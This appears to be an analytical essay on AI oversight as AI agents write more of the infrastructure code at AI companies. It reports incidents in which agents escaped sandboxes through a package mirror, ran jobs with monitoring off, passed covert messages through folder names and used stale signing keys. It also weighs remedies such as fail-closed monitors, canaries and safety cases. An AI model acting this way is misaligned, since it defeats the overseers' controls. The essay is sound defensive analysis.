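Past failures may be a poor guide to future ones, because AI models now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies. People therefore increasingly oversee models using software that those models or their predecessors wrote.

### Users of the cluster or builders of it

Redwood Research asks what hundreds of thousands of AI agents doing research inside an AI company would be allowed to change. In the better case, they only use the company's computing cluster. An agent submits its experiment to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, and existing software stops the job from accessing anything the agent isn't permitted to access. In the worse case, agents also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system, the routers and the software that links the processors.

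An agent that writes the cluster's scheduler can introduce a flaw in it, whereas someone who only uses the cluster has to find an existing flaw to get past the scheduler. A reviewer who finds the agent's flaw may not be able to tell whether the agent introduced it by accident or on purpose.

Redwood considers it dangerous to give AI agents even a researcher's ordinary access. The agents might start copies of a model without permission, or plant harmful examples in the training data for the next model. Letting them rewrite the infrastructure would add a large new source of risk.

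### Why a company might let agents rewrite it

One reason is efficiency. Researchers often waste computing time to save their own, for example by rebuilding a clean container so that leftover software can't spoil an experiment. In Redwood's scenario, a company's computing power grows sevenfold while its agents do the work of about six million programmers, perhaps 10,000 times as many as it had before. Each worker then has roughly a thousandth as much computing power as before. (The author calls these numbers sloppy.)

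With computing time that scarce, agents might share machines or even accounts. The company might not need any new security software, but it would stop using some of the software that keeps jobs apart. It would also be harder to track what agents tell each other. Agents on a shared processor can signal to each other by making it busy or idle, and preventing this usually means leaving some capacity unused.

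The pressure to share environments may be weaker than this suggests. If one careless agent can ruin a hundred other agents' experiments, separate environments may take less work than a shared one.

New hardware is another reason. Manufacturers are still developing networking equipment for AI, and some of it includes routers that customers can program themselves. The code they run on those routers affects security.

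Agents might also make existing infrastructure faster. Redwood guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't critical to security, such as better model designs, but some may come from security-critical, low-level network settings.

Finally, a company might rewrite its infrastructure for security. It may fear that spies know of flaws in commercial software, or it may hurriedly rebuild a data centre to protect it physically and then find that no existing cloud service fits. A hasty rewrite could introduce more flaws than it removes.

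Redwood's author is "quite unsure" how strong these pressures will be. He doesn't know how much inefficiency comes from the security-critical parts, and the infrastructure engineers he consulted mostly hadn't thought about this future.

### A hazard analysis of today's coding agents

Agents already change code inside AI companies. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied this practice with methods from older safety-critical industries. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the organization SaferAI, used public documents to model a generic AI developer with sandboxes, monitors and human code review. They applied three methods:

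- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a description of how a system should run and looks for gaps, such as a decision that nobody has the job of making.
- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who can give which commands, then asks how each command could lead to harm.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variation in people's work, without any part having failed.

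The paper's main worked example of STPA starts from the hazard that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. The safety team's order to kill an agent is one command that should limit the damage. Analysts using STPA consider what happens if the team doesn't give the order, gives it needlessly, gives it too early or too late, or stops applying it too soon. In the example, the order comes too late, after the agent has produced something harmful.

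The analysts then look for causes. The team may have recognized the problem but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. In both cases the monitor, the staff and the kill command work, so testing each one separately would not reveal the delay. The company must therefore detect when a model has become too capable for its safeguards, and then either strengthen them or restrict the model.

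A late shutdown order matters more if the agent writes infrastructure, because shutting down the agent doesn't remove its code. In one scenario from the paper's longer list, automated systems pick up harmful output before the order arrives. In another, programs the agent started keep running after it is shut down.

Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents don't name anyone who keeps the policy on models' access up to date or has the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents name an executive who can approve temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw that approval. The team stresses that the companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so.

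Two of the patterns found with FRAM concern AI-written code. In "codebase saturation", agents read the existing code before writing more. As their code, tests and documentation accumulate, any consistent blind spot becomes part of the standard by which people and programs judge the next change. In "rationale-anchored review", the agent submits its code with an explanation, and the reviewer checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make this mistake.

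The team used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, which they checked, and to group them into broader types. Other analysts might have drawn up a different list, and the team did not confirm that any of this happens at a real company. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that is trying to evade the controls.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded one pattern, the gradual decay of the control infrastructure, because they considered it a matter of ordinary software quality management. Leaving it out is reasonable in a paper about new kinds of hazard, but much of oversight depends on ordinary software quality.

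### How much code AI already writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. In January, a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that OpenAI and Google also report shares of at least 75%.

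The total amount of code has grown too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A colleague who spent an hour a day reading that engineer's code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read it as carefully. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models. One researcher's remarks don't establish how common this is.

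### Twice the output, and less reading

The best measurements of review come from outside the AI laboratories. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code.)

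Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share that the company merged drifted down slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Review changed much more:

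| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total volume of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 is about nine times 0.11). The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so people were doing more real reviewing than before but couldn't keep up.

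AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size. Studies of public projects have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written changes, though changes from all five were merged faster on average. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes that a person made with an AI closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

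None of this is much evidence about security-critical code. Anthropic's 80% is an average over all the code it merges. If security-critical code makes up 2% of those lines, Claude could have written all of it or none of it and the average could still be 80%. Anthropic may also check that code more strictly. According to Carlucci and colleagues, its April report describes human review before code joins shared codebases, with extra tests for security-relevant code.

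The merge and revert rates are weak evidence too. A team undoes a change when somebody notices a problem, and a missing permission check causes no visible problem until someone exploits it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. The gain in output was also small and not statistically significant in the company's older code. If a developer's schedulers and access controls are also old code, the study is least informative about the software that human oversight depends on.

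### The case that AI will make infrastructure safer

AI can also find and repair flaws, possibly much faster than people can. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

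Automated review can catch flaws before they do harm. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which its own engineers had missed, and found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of them. The company doesn't report how many false alarms this would have raised, but a tool that catches a third of what good engineers miss, and works without fatigue, is very valuable.

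AI workers could also tolerate stricter rules. Suppose each job needs separate permission for every file it reads, and each request takes five minutes. An employee who makes 20 requests a day loses an hour and 40 minutes, so she soon asks for broad access and gets it. An agent can easily file every request. Redwood itself gives this as a reason why agents might improve security.

Agents could also check settings continuously, confirming thousands of times a week that every sandbox meant to be offline is offline. People seldom check that often.

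Rewriting infrastructure with AI might even reduce the risk. OpenAI's agents escaped through a large commercial package mirror. A company with plenty of AI labour could replace such a product with a small program that only fetches packages, which would come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to test a security mechanism completely.

In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris suggests that AI could make security "wildly easier" through several mechanisms other than the usual one of using AI to harden software. Some of the people most worried about agents inside AI companies therefore also expect AI to help a great deal with defense.

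### What would decide which side grows faster

A simple calculation with invented starting figures shows how either side could win. Suppose that, without AI, a company merges 1,000 changes a week. The changes proposed each week contain ten serious flaws, and reviewers catch half, so five get through. If these flaws stay in the code for 40 weeks on average, about 200 are present at any time.

Now output rises eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, while the rate of flaws per change stays the same. People still catch half of the flaws, a generous assumption given how thin review became at the company He and colleagues studied. An automated reviewer catches a third of what people miss, so about 27 flaws get through each week.

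| | Flaws that get through each week | Average time until repair | Flaws present at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 40 weeks | 200 |
| With AI, repairs as slow as before | 27 | 40 weeks | about 1,070 |
| With AI, repairs about five times as fast | 27 | 7.5 weeks | 200 |
| With AI, repairs within a week | 27 | 1 week | 27 |

The company can end up much safer even though more flaws get through, provided it repairs them quickly enough. Anthropic says that after Glasswing the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

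The average also hides the flaws that AI reviewers are bad at finding. If the reviewing model resembles the one that wrote the code, both may make the same mistakes, and the resulting flaws could remain for years while the average looks excellent. Reviewers can't recognize other flaws, like the graders' access to models' reasoning, unless someone has written down what the software is supposed to do.

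Deliberate sabotage would change the risk most. A misaligned agent could plant a flaw, a reviewer with the same aims could let it through, and the agent could use it the same day. Faster repairs would help little, so the company would have to keep untrusted models away from the most critical code or have independent reviewers check every line.

Companies could collect the data to settle much of this. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for developers to record how often defects of each severity occur, how long they take to discover, and how much human and automated review each defect had received. The records would be most useful if they separated security-critical code from the rest.

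Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and don't show when automation has gone too far. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, development of that piece would stop until somebody understood it.

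## Repairing the infrastructure and proving the repair

Even if somebody at a company can explain a piece of infrastructure, an auditor still has to find out whether it works. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published repair plans. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack sets out work on containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and Anthropic described its own changes in a post on August 31. On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, all part of the US government, published ten voluntary practices for developers. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where others write AI, because of a recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

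An assessor can start with the remedies that work even if nobody is paying attention, and end with those that depend on someone acting in time.

### What can the environment reach?

In July, OpenAI's test jobs had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a package mirror that did. OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet either directly or indirectly. It runs their code in virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), with one network barrier around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. Neither a job nor a service it has taken over should be able to change these barriers. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access at all.

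Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also asks outside testers to allow only one connection out of the sandbox, to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. If Anthropic and Irregular had followed that rule in the spring, they would probably have found the open connections before any model did.

Cutting connections mainly addresses misconfigurations. It also limits the damage from a zero-day, because an agent that breaks one service then faces another barrier.

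It's also the remedy that slows research most visibly. After the July attack, OpenAI paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the runs one by one. On August 18, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many training and test runs of its next model, Astra, were still waiting for a secure environment.

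Sealing a sandbox can also make agents more likely to attack it. A task that depends on an online document becomes impossible without a connection, and tasks like that first led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved. A developer who closes the connections without checking whether the tasks can still be solved may strengthen the sandbox but cause more agents to try to break it.

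### Who shares a login?

Removing the mirror's shared credential in early July was sensible, but it didn't keep OpenAI's agents off the internet for long. The rebuilt mirror still issued access tokens, some valid for a year, to users who hadn't logged in. The agents also rebuilt their message board by putting messages in folder names. They could do this because OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about, but they needed only some way to write where others could read. OpenAI later removed the mirror from the environment.

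Separate credentials limit how far a break-in spreads. They also help investigators, who can't tell which of a thousand jobs did something if all of them used one login. Credentials should also be short-lived, as allied governments recommended for agents in May 2026 guidance, according to CyberScoop. In July, some of OpenAI's agents found signing keys in old files. A key that expires in an hour would be useless to an agent that found it that way a week later. Short lifetimes help much less against an agent that steals a fresh key and uses it immediately.

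The main burdens of these repairs are engineering time and annoyance. Someone has to change every script that relied on the old login, and for a while jobs fail because a key has expired. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, and now makes internal services verify each other's identity. It hasn't published how many accounts still have standing access, which an assessor would want to know.

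### Would the safeguards fail together?

Anthropic admits that in the July cases it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants several layers. The prompt should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the world ("You do not have internet access"). Someone should check that the sandbox is sealed, and a monitor should be able to end the run.

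These layers are more separate than they might look, since a wrong network setting doesn't change the prompt and a badly worded prompt doesn't switch off the monitor. But if the monitor judges actions against the stated scope, any mistake in that scope will affect its judgments too. If both sides misunderstand which systems are in bounds, as apparently happened with Irregular, the prompt and the monitor can both be wrong.

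Independent safeguards are less likely to fail from the same cause, though keeping them independent means duplicating some work. Two network barriers provide much less protection when one team runs both from a single administrator's account than when no single login can change both. An assessor can ask engineers to switch off one safeguard in a closed test environment and see whether the next one still works.

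Using AI for security work adds another shared dependence. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This raises the same problem as having a model review code written by a similar one. The three agencies want investigators to check important facts with humans and with models from outside the model family involved, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This may be awkward for a developer, which would have to either show its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor's model or use a weaker model.

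### Can a run start without a monitor?

OpenAI has a rule that tests and reinforcement learning with tools need monitoring. A careful engineer who has read the rule will follow it, but an agent can still launch a program with monitoring switched off, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the cases it disclosed in October. To prevent this, the software that starts jobs has to "fail closed", which means refusing any job without a working monitor and stopping a job if its monitor stops working.

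The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three agencies recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. The agencies also want operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

Failing closed makes otherwise silent failures obvious, because a crashed monitor stops everyone's experiments. Researchers will complain and may ask for exemptions, so an assessor should check the list of exemptions as well as the rule.

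Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the inference compute (the processing used to run models) being monitored. A team with a fixed number of processors would therefore get about 17% less done on those runs, since 1 ÷ 1.2 is about 0.83. If the monitor is down 2% of the time and every run stops with it, the team loses about another week a year.

In August, Anthropic was still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It has used a similar control for training tasks. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the code around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could game, and restored each one only after someone had fixed it. The freeze was expensive, but without it the company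 would have kept training on faulty environments.

Oversight also depends on what is monitored. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the agencies for listing the model, the harness, the host machine and the network as things to monitor but leaving out identity, meaning the logins and tokens with which agents act on other systems. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the events of July support his point. The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents concerned unusual use of identity services. The receiving system's log is also harder for an agent to falsify, because the agent doesn't write it.

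### Who can stop it?

OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June, and the company has since made pausing the default after its most severe alerts. In August it was also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the page. That software would not have ended the June test, because staff did answer.

Automatic stops are likely to become more important. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The classifier Anthropic uses for its own tests already stops a run without waiting for a person.

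The time a run loses to false alarms depends on how many there are and how long each one stops it. Suppose a large run gets ten false alarms a month that nobody can dismiss in time, and each one stops it for three hours. The run loses 30 hours, or about 4% of the month. That seems acceptable, but staff may start to dismiss alarms faster as a result, so an assessor should check what share of severe alerts people now close within minutes.

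On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of argument that Feakins and colleagues trace to older safety-critical industries.

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes OpenAI's process for reviewing a safety case, which has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready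 to pause every run that relied on the case.

The veto is valuable because named people hold it. Carlucci and colleagues had searched developers' public documents and found nobody with clear authority to pause a model. But everyone with a veto here works for OpenAI, and a head of research usually wants the run to happen. Still, only one of them needs to be worried enough to block it.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. I don't think that's a reason to reject them, because even an imperfect case has to list the conditions it depends on, for example that no job can reach the internet and that every tool call reaches the monitors. Engineers can then test those conditions every day. If they don't, the case becomes outdated. The agencies' practices permit this because they allow one risk assessment to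 cover several runs.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have mostly examined what went wrong, and their reviews don't show that the repairs work. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and suggest changes, while METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved.

| Commitment | What the company reports | Outside check reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: fix the mirror's known flaws | Fixed, and mirror later removed from the environment | The mirror's maker helped to validate the patches |
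| OpenAI: virtual machines and two network barriers for risky jobs | Under way in August, described as done in November | None |
| OpenAI: wider monitoring of agents | Required for tests and training with tools since August | METR found gaps in internal monitoring and hasn't checked the fixes |
| OpenAI: safety cases before frontier training | Being introduced in September, in use by November | None |
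| Anthropic: block escape attempts in its own tests | In place by August 31 | None |
| Anthropic: rules for outside testers | Testing resumed under the rules | None |

The government's practices don't appear in the table because they are voluntary and no company has to show that it follows them. They do recommend outside auditors.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that at the start of September METR had published its review of OpenAI's incident, while its review of Anthropic's was only planned. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the company began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. This is a fair challenge, and Anthropic can't meet it with new safeguards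 until someone tests them.

Anthropic had been hardening its systems since early April, with a large part of the company involved. But it now says that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every place where the models run, including partners' machines, before examining how well each one is protected.

Some commitments are easier to observe from outside. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training runs, and a company that only wanted to look careful would probably have done something less disruptive. These decisions show that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but not that it has solved it.

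### Replays and planted events

The simplest test of a repair, which the agencies suggest, is to replay the incident. A repair that fails the replay is inadequate, but passing is weaker evidence that the repair works, because the engineers designed it with that incident in mind.

Staff can learn more about failures nobody has seen yet by planting test events. They insert harmless imitations of misconduct into ordinary activity, such as an agent that appears to copy a password file, and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor misses 1% of such events, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if it catches all 300, staff can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1%. If it misses three of the 300, its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.6% at the same confidence level.

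This works only for events like the planted ones, in places like those where staff planted them. Suppose 2% of agents' activity happens in programs that the monitor can't see. If staff spread 300 events randomly over all activity, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will land in those programs. But if they insert every event through the standard harness, which the monitor reads, none will land there, and the monitor can get a perfect score despite missing that 2%. Staff can't plant events in programs they don't know the monitor is missing, so they should randomly choose where to plant them from a list that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the cluster's own list of running processes.

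Staff can also plant a canary, which is a bait password or file that no legitimate job would touch. If someone uses the password, an agent or an intruder has got somewhere it shouldn't be, though a canary doesn't measure coverage. The agencies recommend canaries, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

Most planted events test only the monitor. A few should also test the on-call engineer and the stop command, preferably on a Sunday night. Developers can't page engineers 300 times for practice, so these drills will provide less evidence. Ten drills without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a process that fails 26% of the time, and it would take 59 to bring that upper bound below 5%. As with honeypots, developers also have to keep these events out of training data.

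### Attacking the same rule every day

Later changes can undo a repair within months. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which may have looked harmless. A yearly audit would find such a gap after six months on average, while a daily test capable of detecting it would find it within a day.

The test needs a precise rule, for example that no job in a given cluster can connect to the internet. Programs or AI agents then keep trying to break that rule. OpenAI says teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

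Asking a capable model to break out of its sandbox needs some care. Anthropic wants the model to stop and report if it succeeds. It also wants people to watch the test closely, with no internet access for the model and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The agencies advise using AI attackers only where a step outside the permitted scope couldn't harm critical systems.

The attacker should also be at least as capable as the model that the sandbox has to hold. Withstanding last year's model doesn't show that a sandbox will hold a newer one, which is presumably why Anthropic asks testers to use the model under evaluation as the attacker. That model might still find a hole and not report it. Engineers can check for this to some extent by leaving a known hole in a copy of the environment and seeing whether the model reports it, though a model that recognized the test could report that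 hole and not the others it found.

When Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software. It did find various incorrect settings that models had used, though none led to a break-in to outside systems. For now, routine checks of settings may therefore find more problems than sophisticated attacks would.

### What a proof can add

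Even a large number of tests covers only some of the ways a program could break a rule. In formal verification, people specify mathematically what a program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code always does it.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program can use. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and the original proof took well over ten person-years. A kernel like this comes about as close as anything has to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a security mechanism completely.

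The proof shows that the kernel's code matches its specification. Later proofs show that a correctly configured system keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data. The original proof assumes that the processor works as described and that the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions for certain processors. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, or signals that programs can send each other through timing.

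A proof also can't show whether the specification is the right one. A proved kernel under Irregular's test environments would still have carried traffic to the internet, because someone had left the connection open. In OpenAI's case, a proved kernel might have blocked the agents that used an operating system flaw on July 19, but not the ones that abused the mirror.

Developers should therefore save proof for small parts that a lot depends on, like the gateway that decides which connections may leave a cluster. Proof is slow, and any change to the code means more proof work, so it suits parts that rarely change better than code that researchers rewrite every week. AI could greatly reduce this work. The computer checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI, though they would still have to read the specification themselves.

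### Doesn't this take people away from alignment research?

One could object that this work protects people from today's models while the harder problem, building models that aren't inclined to break out, gets less attention. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it put hardening ahead of other work, including research where necessary. OpenAI's restrictions also delayed safety experiments, although the company is moving those to the new environments first.

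However, the people Anthropic describes moving came mostly from outside alignment research. The engineers had been working on products, and the researchers it mentions came from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If these people would otherwise have built another product feature or sped up a training run, alignment research lost little.

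Some of the repairs are also alignment work. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model did nothing as bad before that training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Eighty faulty environments together give a model much more exposure to cheating than a few that slip through, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm ordinary faults do. But it is good evidence that repairing a grader can make the next model behave better.

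Alignment researchers also rely on the infrastructure for their results. A team that spends a year on a training method and measures it with a broken evaluation may have wasted the year.

The objection is strongest for the few people who understand both models and security, since they can't do both jobs at once. It also applies if a company treats a secure sandbox as permission to train a model it understands less. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see what a model does when its environment is set up incorrectly. Developers need both that test and engineers who make sure the environment is set up correctly. If a company has cut one to pay for the other, an assessor should be able to see it in the staffing figures.
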